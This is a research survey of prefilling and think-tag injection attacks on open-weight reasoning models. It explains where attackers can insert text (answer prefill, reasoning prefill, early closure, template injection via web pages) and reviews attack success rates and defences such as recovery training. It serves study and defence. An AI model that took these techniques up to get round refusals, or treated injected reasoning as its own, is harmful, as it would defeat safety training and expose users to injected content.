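# Prefilling and think-tag injection against open-weight reasoning models

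## How a reasoning model's output is assembled and who controls it

Prefilling means placing text at the start of a language model's output so that the model continues from words it did not produce. Developers use it for harmless purposes, such as setting the format of an answer. It also weakens refusals. A model will often carry out a dangerous request it would otherwise decline if someone else has written a compliant opening to its answer. Think-tag injection applies the same idea to models that reason before they answer. Someone writes part of the reasoning, ends it early, or presents invented reasoning as the model's own.

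Open-weight reasoning models are the most exposed to these attacks. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and so control how it runs. A reasoning model is trained to write out its reasoning before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are examples of open-weight reasoning models. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A few supplied words can undo that training because of how these models produce text.

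### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next one. The software running the model draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it draws the token that ends the message. This loop doesn't record which tokens the model produced and which came from elsewhere. The software also rebuilds the conversation for each new request by resubmitting all the earlier messages, as Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) point out in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*.

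A chat template joins system text, user text and model output into one token sequence with a fixed layout. It marks the boundaries between them with reserved tokens called control tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, gives the example of two chat models that were both built on the base model Mistral-7B but use different control tokens. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template usually ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

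The table shows one complete sequence in the Qwen3 format. The request and the beginnings of the reasoning and answer come from Qwen's *Quickstart*, the developer's introduction to running the model.

| Slot | What stands there | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens the user's turn | Template |
| 2 | "Give me a short introduction to large language models." | User |
| 3 | Marker that ends a message | Template |
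| 4 | Marker that opens the model's turn | Template |
| 5 | Marker that opens the thinking block | Template or model |
| 6 | Reasoning: "Okay, the user is asking for a short introduction …" | Model |
| 7 | Marker that closes the thinking block | Model |
| 8 | Final answer: "Large language models (LLMs) are advanced artificial intelligence systems …" | Model |
| 9 | Marker that ends a message | Model |

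Slots 5 to 7 make up the thinking block, which holds the reasoning. The text after it is the final answer, meant for the user. Who writes slot 5 depends on the model. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template of QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, always opens the block, whereas Qwen3's template leaves that to the model when reasoning is switched on.

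Only a marker token separates the reasoning from the answer. In Qwen3, the closing marker is token number 151668. Qwen's sample program finds the last occurrence of this token in the output and labels everything up to it as thinking and everything after it as the answer. If the token is missing, the program treats the whole output as the answer. Anyone who can write tokens into the sequence can therefore move the boundary.

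### Four places to insert text

Write x for the sequence the model receives, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of its output. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe normal generation as drawing each token given the request and all the output so far:

yₜ ~ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Under a prefill of k tokens, someone else fixes the first k. Call them ŷ₁ to ŷₖ. Free generation starts one token later:

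yₖ₊₁ ~ P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The second formula differs from the first only in the history it conditions on. In a reasoning model, y includes both the thinking block and the final answer, so a prefill can end at any point in either.

A *reasoning prefill* goes at the start of slot 6, just after the marker that opens the thinking block. It leaves the block open, so the model continues the supplied reasoning, closes the block itself and then writes its answer. This gives the model some room to change course.

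An *answer prefill* goes at the start of slot 8. The earlier slots must already contain an empty thinking block, reasoning the model wrote on an earlier pass, or reasoning the attacker invented. In Hugging Face's software, prefilling the ordinary content field makes the template close the reasoning block before generation begins, while prefilling the reasoning field leaves the block open.

*Early closure* inserts the slot 7 marker early, so the thinking block ends before the model has reasoned and the answer starts immediately. This removes the text in which the model might have objected, but adds no argument for complying. An attacker can combine early closure with an answer prefill.

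*Template injection* inserts text into slot 2 or any other text the model takes in, such as a document. The inserted text spells out control tokens, followed by invented reasoning. If the software converts those characters into real control tokens, the model treats what follows as its own output, even though the user's turn has not ended. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) uses this property as a defence by adding to the user's text the marker that opens a thinking block, followed by a sentence resolving to check whether the request is safe. An attacker can use the same mechanism to insert a sentence with the opposite purpose.

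An example with invented probabilities shows how a fixed opening affects refusals. A model without a thinking block receives a harmful request. It starts with a refusal 95% of the time, and always completes it. The other 5% of the time it starts with a [compliant opening], but still goes on to refuse in 10% of those cases. Its overall chance of refusing is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.955. If someone supplies the [compliant opening], the software no longer samples those first tokens, so the model can't start with a refusal. The chance of a refusal falls to 0.10, even though the model's weights are the same. Researchers call this shallow alignment, meaning that the effect of safety training lies mostly in the first few output tokens.

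Suppose the model now has a thinking block and, after a compliant reasoning prefill, still goes on to refuse 60% of the time. The chance of a refusal is then 0.60 if the attacker leaves the block open, against 0.10 if the attacker closes it and puts the same words at the start of the answer. Real models may not show the same ordering, and experiments disagree about how much an open block helps.

### The same operations in ordinary use

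Prefilling is a documented feature and doesn't require a flaw in the software. Hugging Face's guide starts the response with the first characters of an object in JSON, a structured data format, and the model completes it. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* starts the answer with the marker that opens a Python code block, so that the model returns code without commentary. In its 2025 guidance, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommended prefill to skip preambles and keep a role-play character consistent, but only with extended thinking off.

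Researchers also use prefilling in experiments. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies models that keep reasoning after being told not to, and its strongest condition supplies an answer with only the result left to fill in. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) places one fixed sentence about the speaker's intent in the thinking block to test how reasoning changes a model's interpretation of words such as "some" and "or".

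Early closure is also a product feature. Hybrid models can run with or without reasoning, and some switch it off with an empty thinking block. Qwen3's developers built this into training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the training examples without reasoning keep an empty block before the response, and a developer who wants no reasoning inserts the same block. This block is a prefill in the model's turn, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes it. Its effect varies by model. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which measures how well models answer questions about images and video without reasoning, found that for the five Qwen3.5 models, the empty block produces the same prompt as the official off switch. For Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, the two prompts differ slightly, and accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty block than with the switch.

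Qwen3 also allows a token budget for reasoning. If the closing marker has not appeared when the budget runs out, the software appends a stock sentence about limited time, followed by the marker, and then generates the answer from the reasoning so far. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the model was not trained for this; the ability emerged from training on both thinking and non-thinking modes. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a blunter version for saving tokens, in which the whole thinking block is one ready-made sentence stating that the thinking is done.

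A model cannot treat these insertions as signs of an attack, because an attacker's empty block contains exactly the same tokens as one a customer uses to cut costs. A defence inside the model therefore has to respond to the request and to the content of the inserted text.

### Who can insert what

A person who runs an open-weight model locally controls every slot in the table. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) shows how little work this takes with vLLM, a common program for running models. vLLM's chat interface applies the template to the user's messages, but its text-completion interface accepts a sequence the user has already assembled, with any text after any marker. The local user can also change the sampling settings and retry without limit. With more effort, they could edit the weights to remove refusal altogether, producing an abliterated model. Prefilling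 works on the model as released and needs neither training nor a search for adversarial text.

Running a model locally also removes the other protections. A company that hosts a closed model can run separate filters on its servers, one checking the request and another the output. The downloaded weights do not contain these filters, and even when a developer publishes one alongside the model, the user can leave it off. Struppek and colleagues conclude that open-weight models must rely mainly on protections trained into the weights. This leaves the model's refusal as the main barrier, and prefilling acts directly on it.

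Users have less control over a model's output when they access it through a hosted service. Brůna and colleagues assume an attacker who has ordinary access to the service and knows its message format, but has no access to the weights. The provider's software determines what such an attacker can insert, so the same open-weight model can have a thinking block that users can edit at one provider but not at another. For instance, DeepSeek's service accepts an opening supplied by the user, while Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks and, for certain accounts and models, rejects a request if the text before such a block has changed. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, that check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

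An attacker who controls neither the software nor the account, such as someone who writes a web page that a model will later process, can use only template injection. In this case the user is the victim. The attack works only if the service lets through control tokens from outside text.

### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers report the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the output harmful. The judge is nearly always another language model, and studies differ in which part of the output they give it.

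For reasoning models, judging only the final answer can cut the reported attack success rate (ASR) to about half of what it would be if the reasoning were judged too. Li and colleagues count a response as safe only if both its reasoning and its final answer are safe. They tested nine reasoning models on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, with text inserted at the start of the response. On average, the judge rated the reasoning unsafe in 26.0% of cases, the final answer unsafe in 16.6%, and at least one of the two unsafe in 32.5%.

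The choice between scoring the whole response and scoring only the final answer also affects comparisons between modes. Without any inserted text, Qwen3-32B had an ASR of 7.0% on SorryBench with reasoning off. With reasoning on, its ASR was 21.9% for the whole response, about three times as high, but 13.3% for the final answer, less than twice as high.

The right figure depends on who can read the thinking block. A local user can read all of it, but a user of a service that hides the reasoning sees only the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count harmful reasoning as a success even when the final answer is a refusal, because they found that the reasoning often contained orderly instructions or working code. A judge that sees a harmful prefill may attribute the attacker's words to the model. Struppek and colleagues keep the prefill from their judges, and Brůna and colleagues strip it before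 scoring.

Older studies often judged whether an output was harmful by searching for stock refusal phrases. That method does badly on reasoning models, which discuss law and ethics in the thinking block whether or not they go on to help. Yang checked it against 1,440 hand-labelled outputs and found that only 60% of the outputs it flagged as harmful were harmful (its precision).

The number of attempts affects the measured success rate as much as the judge does. Struppek and colleagues try five variants of each of 23 kinds of prefill, and one of their measures counts a request as broken if any of the 115 attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, that measure would be about 90%. They therefore also send each request 115 times with no prefill, and the difference between the two results is the effect of prefilling.

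Some studies instead report a safety score, the share of responses to harmful requests that are judged safe. This score equals 100% minus the ASR when both count single responses under the same judge. If the ASR counts an attack as successful when any of several tries works, the two no longer add up to 100%. For example, a model that is safe in 60% of single responses would produce at least one unsafe response in five independent tries 92% of the time.

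## 2023 and 2024: forced openings on chat models

Researchers first studied prefilling on chat models without a thinking block, such as Meta's Llama-2 and the Llama-based Vicuna. Newer models have since replaced them, so the attack success rates below are a poor guide to current systems. Most research on reasoning models still builds on the explanation that this early work produced, shallow alignment.

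### Simple openings against early open models

In December 2023, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues showed in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that putting a few words at the start of the answer could defeat the refusals of early open models. Earlier attackers had mostly worked on the user's message, using an automated search for a string of characters that would make the model comply. The search could take one to two hours per request. Working on the user's message made sense for closed models, where the attacker can write only in the user's turn, but someone who has downloaded the model can also write the start of its answer.

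Vega and colleagues tested four models on 485 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They compared the models' normal behaviour with their behaviour under two kinds of answer prefill. One was a short [compliant opening]. The other added a few words that broke off mid-sentence, just where the requested content would begin, on the theory that a model is less likely to refuse from that point. A small base model wrote each longer opening in about a second. The table shows the ASR in percent.

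| Model and judge | No prefill | Compliant opening | Opening that breaks off in mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, automatic judge | 0.0 | about 20 | 66.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, human judge | 0.4 | 35.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2 13B, automatic judge | 0.0 | 22.9 | 51.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, automatic judge | 6.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna 13B, automatic judge | 1.2 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

Without a prefill, all four models looked fairly safe. The short opening worked on both Vicuna models, and the longer one was barely more effective. The Llama-2 models were more resistant, especially to the short opening, but under the same automatic judge the longer one still succeeded on 66% of requests for the 7B model and 51% for the 13B model.

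The two rows for Llama-2 7B also show how much the judge matters. The automatic judge, Llama Guard, missed many harmful answers, apparently because they also contained phrases of apology or refusal. A single author assigned the human labels and counted an answer as harmful even if the model backed out after giving harmful content. Neither judge measured whether the answers were useful. Vega and colleagues observed that some successful attacks produced only very general or possibly wrong information.

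Two months earlier, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, had already forced openings on four other open models. They added a large constant to the score of each token they wanted, which made the model practically certain to choose it. This has the same effect as a prefill. When they forced only the opening, an automatic judge rated between 64% and 84% of the answers harmful, depending on the model.

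Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for the same opening in the user's message. On three of the four models, this worked much less well than forcing it. For a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, the ASR was 24% when they asked for the opening and 64% when they forced it. A model can ignore an instruction in the user's turn, but it has to continue from the text already in its own turn. Vicuna was the exception, with 87% for asking and 81% for forcing, apparently because it followed the instruction so readily that forcing the opening gained nothing.

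*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) extended prefilling attacks to hosted Claude models, whose service offered prefilling as a feature at the time.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

These experiments showed that forced openings worked, but didn't explain why they worked so easily on models trained to refuse. In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed shallow alignment as an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that after the first few output tokens, a safety-trained model behaves much like the base model, which is the pre-trained model before any safety training.

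On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Google's Gemma-7B was just as uniform. Qi and colleagues then placed such phrases at the start of the *base* models' answers. The rate of harmful output from the Llama-2 base model fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot" as a prefill, and to 2.1% with a slightly longer refusal. The base model had not been trained to refuse, but its training on ordinary text was enough for it to continue a refusal that had already been started. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words more likely.

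To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base model one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. It grows when P gives high probability to tokens that Q considers unlikely.

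The comparison needed text on which to run both models. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied a harmful answer y to each of the 330 requests x. At each position k, both models received the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, and Qi and colleagues calculated

Dₖ = D( P_aligned(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

In an invented example, the only two possible tokens are a refusal token and a compliance token. At the first position, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 1.99. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives 0.12 and 0.88, and the base model still gives 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is now about 0.002, so safety training has changed almost nothing at that position.

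The real models followed this pattern. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the way developers train models to refuse. In supervised training, the model imitates example answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model for answers it produced itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely correct what would come after one.

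The KL result is not conclusive on its own, because other researchers had already found that aligned and base models converge as an answer gets longer, even when safety is not at issue. Qi and colleagues' direct test of behaviour is stronger evidence. They prefilled the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let the aligned model continue. The ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat was near zero with no prefill, 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty, so five tokens produced about three-quarters of the ASR that forty did. GPT-4 scored each output from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

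The same explanation covers several attacks that don't use a prefill. Attackers who search for adversarial strings usually try to make an affirmative opening more likely. Sampling many answers at different settings eventually produces one without the usual refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first tokens of an answer most. Six training steps on 100 such examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

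Qi and colleagues also tested the idea by protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning. They repeated the attack with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. After full training on the harmful examples, the ASR was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty and 86.2% with a weak penalty at every position. Protecting the opening tokens was enough to preserve most of the refusals, as one would expect if refusals depend on those tokens.

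### Training a model to turn back

If refusals fail because training never reaches the later tokens, the obvious remedy is to train those tokens as well. Let h be a harmful answer, with first token h₁. The probability that the model produces it is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Ordinary safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. A prefill supplies h₁ and removes that factor, leaving the second one untouched. Qi and colleagues therefore set out to lower the second factor, using what they called safety recovery examples. They built and used them as follows:

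1. They collected 256 harmful requests that did not overlap with their test sets. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote a refusal r to each request x, and a jailbroken copy of the same model wrote a harmful answer h.
2. For each training example, they chose a number k. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k was a random whole number from 1 to 100.
3. They placed the first k tokens of h at the start of the model's answer and trained the model to continue with r. The text often breaks off in the middle of a harmful sentence and turns abruptly into a refusal. It doesn't read naturally, which is why such examples hardly ever occur in normal training data.
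4. They mixed in harmless requests x′, paired with the original model's own answers y′, so that the model would keep its usual behaviour elsewhere. Each training batch contained 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones.

The training objective combines the two kinds of example:

minimise over θ: α · E[ −log P_θ(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log P_θ(y′ | x′) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, E is an average over the training examples, and α, set to 0.2, is the weight on safety. The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the refusal even after k tokens of a harmful answer. The second is small when the model still answers harmless requests as it did before. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model does not learn to produce them.

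The table gives the ASR in percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial string, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Adversarial string, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
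| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

Prefilling nearly stopped working, and the other attacks weakened even though the training had not included them. The model lost little general ability. In the conference version, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) report that its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding moved by 1.3 points or less. None of these tests is designed to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

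The experiment had other limits. Meta's safety training data was not public, so Qi and colleagues could only add their examples to a finished model, and they did this with only one model. The longest prefill in the table is 40 tokens, well within the range the model had seen in training. A user with the weights could also weaken the protection by fine-tuning on harmful examples, which raised the ASR back up to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

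A later replication answered some of these doubts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) trained four open models on recovery examples and compared the results with ordinary refusal training on the same data. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary training only reduced the ASR under prefilling from 86.8% to 82.7%, while recovery examples reduced it to 3.0%. For Llama-2 7B, ordinary training raised the ASR from 30.1% to 64.5%, while recovery examples reduced it to 0.2%. The gain therefore came from showing the models how to recover after a harmful opening rather than from training them on more ordinary refusals.

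Llama 3 also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests after recovery training (20.0%) than after ordinary refusal training (39.5%), though both sets of training data included examples meant to limit over-refusal. Recovery training protected less consistently against other attacks. An attack that presents the request as a coding task still succeeded 46.7% of the time on Llama 3 and 92.5% on Mistral 7B. Xie and colleagues then proposed a stronger method that also disrupts the model's internal signal for refusal during training.

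### Examples in the prompt as a defence

Retraining takes computing power and access to the weights. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (December 2024), Xue, Liu and colleagues tested whether examples in the prompt could teach a model the same behavior. Language models often pick up a pattern from a few examples without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning.

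Xue and colleagues put sample exchanges before the harmful request. In one version, each sample answer was a plain refusal. In the other, each answer began by agreeing, then switched to a refusal with "However". In a varied form of the second version, the switch came at different points. They then prefilled six tokens of a [compliant opening] and measured the ASR on nine models and three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the ASR for five of the models, in percent, as scored by an automatic judge. "Turning back" refers to the varied form.

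| Model | AdvBench, no examples | AdvBench, plain refusals | AdvBench, turning back | SorryBench, no examples | SorryBench, turning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 86.7 | 28.3 | 0.2 | 69.6 | 18.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 27.1 | 22.7 | 9.2 | 34.4 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 42.0 | 37.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.4 | 93.3 | 63.1 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 92.5 | 93.7 | 15.0 | 68.2 | 62.9 |

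Examples of plain refusals made little difference, except on Falcon. They show a model how to refuse at the start of an answer, but the prefill has already supplied the start. Examples that begin to comply and then refuse worked far better on AdvBench, which fits the result from training. Most of the benefit disappeared on SorryBench, which covers a wider range of unsafe topics. Mistral remained vulnerable on both. More examples helped, but Xue and colleagues suggest that eight may be the best compromise between protection and prompt length.

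The defence was also weaker when the attacker combined a prefill with a jailbreak prompt in the user's message. On a third set of requests, Vicuna 7B's ASR was 10% with the prefill alone and between 72% and 78% with a jailbreak prompt added.

The ASR also depended heavily on the judge. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 22.9% on AdvBench under the automatic judge but 73.1% under a search for refusal phrases. The model often completed the sentence it was given by repeating the request without adding anything harmful, and the phrase search counted this as a successful attack because it found no refusal. Xue and colleagues also stopped each answer after 65 new tokens, so their figures leave out any refusal or harmful detail that might have come later.

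The main drawback was over-refusal. With the turning-back examples in the prompt, most of the models refused many more harmless requests, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xue and colleagues suspect that sentences which agree and then reverse themselves are too rare in pre-training text for models to learn when a reversal is appropriate.

A more basic problem for open-weight models is that a local user can delete the examples. The method could protect only a hosted service that lets customers prefill answers but keeps control of the text before those answers. Many later defences that act while the model runs have the same limit.

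### What researchers believed at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, shallow alignment had become a leading explanation for prefilling attacks. Xue and colleagues called it the most straightforward one, and ICLR (2025), a major machine learning conference, named Qi and colleagues' paper one of its three Outstanding Papers in April 2025. Deeper alignment looked like a promising but incomplete remedy. In an article for Princeton University, O'Regan (2025) reported that Prateek Mittal, who led the project with Peter Henderson, considered it necessary for a robust defence but not sufficient. Henderson described the trade-off between safety and usefulness as "a careful balancing act".

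Prefilling still worked on later chat models, but its success depended heavily on the model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) tried three simple prefills on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, all of which refused more than 93% of harmful requests without an attack. On the Llama model, the best single prefill had an ASR of 77%, and at least one of the three worked for 90% of the requests. On the Gemma model, the best prefill had an ASR of only 21%.

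It was unclear whether a model that reasons before it answers would escape the problem. OpenAI had introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, and its researchers had proposed deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. There was a good argument that this would help, because such a model can reason about a request at length instead of committing to a response in its first few words. It can then identify the request as harmful and switch to a refusal, a behavior that Qi and colleagues had needed special examples to teach.

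There was also a good argument that reasoning would not protect models, because reasoning is output too. If safety training affected mainly the start of the reasoning, a prefill placed there could bypass it just as a forced opening bypassed a chat model's refusal. A long chain of reasoning might even make matters worse by building on the attacker's premise. Recovery examples offered little guidance, because they taught models to abandon a harmful answer after at most 100 tokens. Researchers began training models to override flawed reasoning only in 2025. The question remained open even for deliberative alignment, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models.

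Outsiders could not settle the question with o1 because OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and gave users no way to edit it. They needed a capable reasoning model with downloadable weights.

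## January to August 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and the editable thinking block

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning anyone could read, cut short or write the opening of. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. These distilled models need much less hardware than R1, and most of the experiments below used them instead of it.

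*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when the model is combined with a separate risk control system. Local users run the model without that system.

### Unsafe thoughts and safer answers

Researchers could score the reasoning separately from the answer because the thinking block was visible. In February 2025, Zhou, Liu and colleagues scored both for R1 and its 70B distilled version in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the safety scores in percent.

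| Harmful requests | R1, thoughts | R1, answers | R1 70B distilled, thoughts | R1 70B distilled, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws and company policies (AIR-Bench) | 48.5 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 46.0 |
| Help with cyberattacks (MITRE) | 4.8 | 7.4 | 20.2 | 22.3 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 38.9 | 49.6 | 35.0 | 43.2 |
| Jailbreak prompts (WildGuard) | 18.9 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 28.7 |

The thoughts were less safe than the answers in every comparison. The gap was widest on the jailbreak prompts, but those figures are the least certain because the ASR given elsewhere in the paper for R1 on the same test implies that about 26% of its answers were safe, not 33%. In the worst cases, the thoughts worked through usable techniques and identified the request as illegal only at the end, and the answer was a refusal. In milder cases, the thoughts identified the problem early and included some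 relevant general information while working toward a safer response.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that R1's reasoning usually determined whether it complied. The model refused if it considered safety and judged the request harmful, and complied if it didn't consider safety or decided the request was acceptable. Someone who can write the reasoning can therefore try to make the model comply.

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the safety of a model's thoughts matches the safety of its answers. The study pooled responses from R1 and its six distilled versions and used Llama Guard to judge thoughts and answers separately. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, both parts were safe in 41.1% of responses and both were unsafe in 34.8%. Unsafe thoughts preceded a safe answer in 22.4%, and safe thoughts preceded an unsafe answer in 1.7%. Answers were therefore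 safe 96% of the time after safe thoughts (41.1 out of 42.8) and 39% of the time after unsafe thoughts (22.4 out of 57.2). On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the corresponding figures were 88% and 18%. These correlations don't establish that unsafe thoughts cause unsafe answers, because an especially persuasive prompt could corrupt both. Isolating the effect of the reasoning requires changing it while keeping the request the same.

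### Writing the first words of R1's reasoning

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, changed the reasoning to audit models rather than attack them. They wanted to list the topics a model refuses to discuss, including ones no tester had thought of. In their main example, a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. R1 normally declines, but when its reasoning is prefilled with a three-word claim to know the subject, it recalls the protests in its reasoning and then describes them in its answer.

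Their crawler, a program that uses each topic it finds to look for more, works in a loop:

1. It asks the model about a sensitive topic and prefills the thinking block with the beginning of a list of subjects to avoid. The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten items.
2. It removes items that repeat earlier ones.
3. For each new item, the model writes six requests on that topic and then tries to answer them, this time without the prefill. If it balks in at least half the cases, the crawler records the topic as refused.
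4. It picks a recorded topic at random and starts again.

The third step is there because a prefill can put the researcher's assumptions into the model's output. A model given the start of a list tends to complete it, whether or not the items are true.

The benefit of the prefill varied by model. On Tulu 3 8B, a chat model with public safety training data, the crawler found 83% of 36 refused topics, while simply asking found 77%. On the 70B distilled R1, the crawler found the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which simply asking missed. It also found ten groups of such topics that Perplexity's "decensored" version of that model still refused when its weights were stored at 8-bit precision, but not at the original precision.

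Rager and colleagues compared five places for the inserted text on the Perplexity model. The start of the thinking block gave the widest coverage, 16 of 17 topics, though many topics came up wherever they put the text. Coverage measures which topics an opening can bring out, not how often it defeats a refusal, so the Tiananmen case doesn't establish a success rate. Another audit, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), offers a reason why so few words can be enough. For nearly all of the 99 most censored topics it examined, R1's reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than its answer did, so the model already had knowledge that its answers left out.

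### Closing the block made R1-type models safer

If reasoning helps a model recognise a harmful request, removing the reasoning should make it less safe. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. They ran the six distilled R1 models under their normal settings and in three others:

- *No thinking* (ZeroThink) is early closure with an empty block.
- *Brief thinking* (LessThink) fills the block with one ready-made sentence, to the effect that the model can answer without much thought, and then closes it.
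- *Extended thinking* (MoreThink) keeps the block open. Each time the model tries to close it, the software replaces the closing marker and can add a word such as "Wait". This stops after ten replacements or 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

The table gives the safety score in percent, first for the 310 requests in StrongReject and then for 250 WildJailbreak prompts. Each model generated one response per request, always choosing the most probable next token. Llama Guard judged the responses. In a pilot study, its labels had matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses.

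| Distilled model | Normal reasoning | No thinking | Brief thinking | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2 / 48.8 | 95.2 / 92.8 | 71.2 / 68.4 | 31.0 / 61.2 |
| 7B | 36.4 / 49.6 | 99.7 / 89.2 | 94.2 / 64.0 | 42.2 / 52.0 |
| 8B | 46.6 / 48.8 | 99.7 / 96.8 | 98.1 / 70.8 | 61.3 / 52.0 |
| 14B | 42.8 / 54.8 | 99.7 / 97.6 | 99.4 / 81.2 | 73.2 / 57.6 |
| 32B | 50.5 / 57.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 92.4 | 76.4 / 58.8 |
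| 70B | 55.3 / 67.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 94.8 | 86.9 / 73.6 |

Early closure raised the 7B model's StrongReject score from 36.4% to 99.7%, and even the 1.5B model reached 95.2%. The effect held under repeated random sampling. When the 7B model answered each of 60 StrongReject requests five times, all five responses were safe for 15.0% of requests with normal reasoning and 96.7% with no reasoning. The full R1 was tested only with normal reasoning, scoring 84.7% on StrongReject and 62.8% on WildJailbreak, so the experiment doesn't show how early closure affects it.

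Part of the gain arises because the judge scores the reasoning as well as the answer, and an empty thinking block contains nothing to flag. Based on the pooled figures above, scoring only the answers would raise the StrongReject safety score under normal reasoning from 41.1% to roughly 63.5%, still far below every figure for early closure.

Another possible explanation is that a model with an empty thinking block refuses everything, but Rager and colleagues found evidence against this. When they forced an empty block on the 70B distilled R1, it refused only three of 100 harmless questions. StrongReject couldn't be used to test this because all its requests are harmful. Rager and colleagues ran the check because they had noticed that the model often closed its own thinking block at once and then gave a stock refusal. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and other responses, 96% of the refusals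 followed an empty block.

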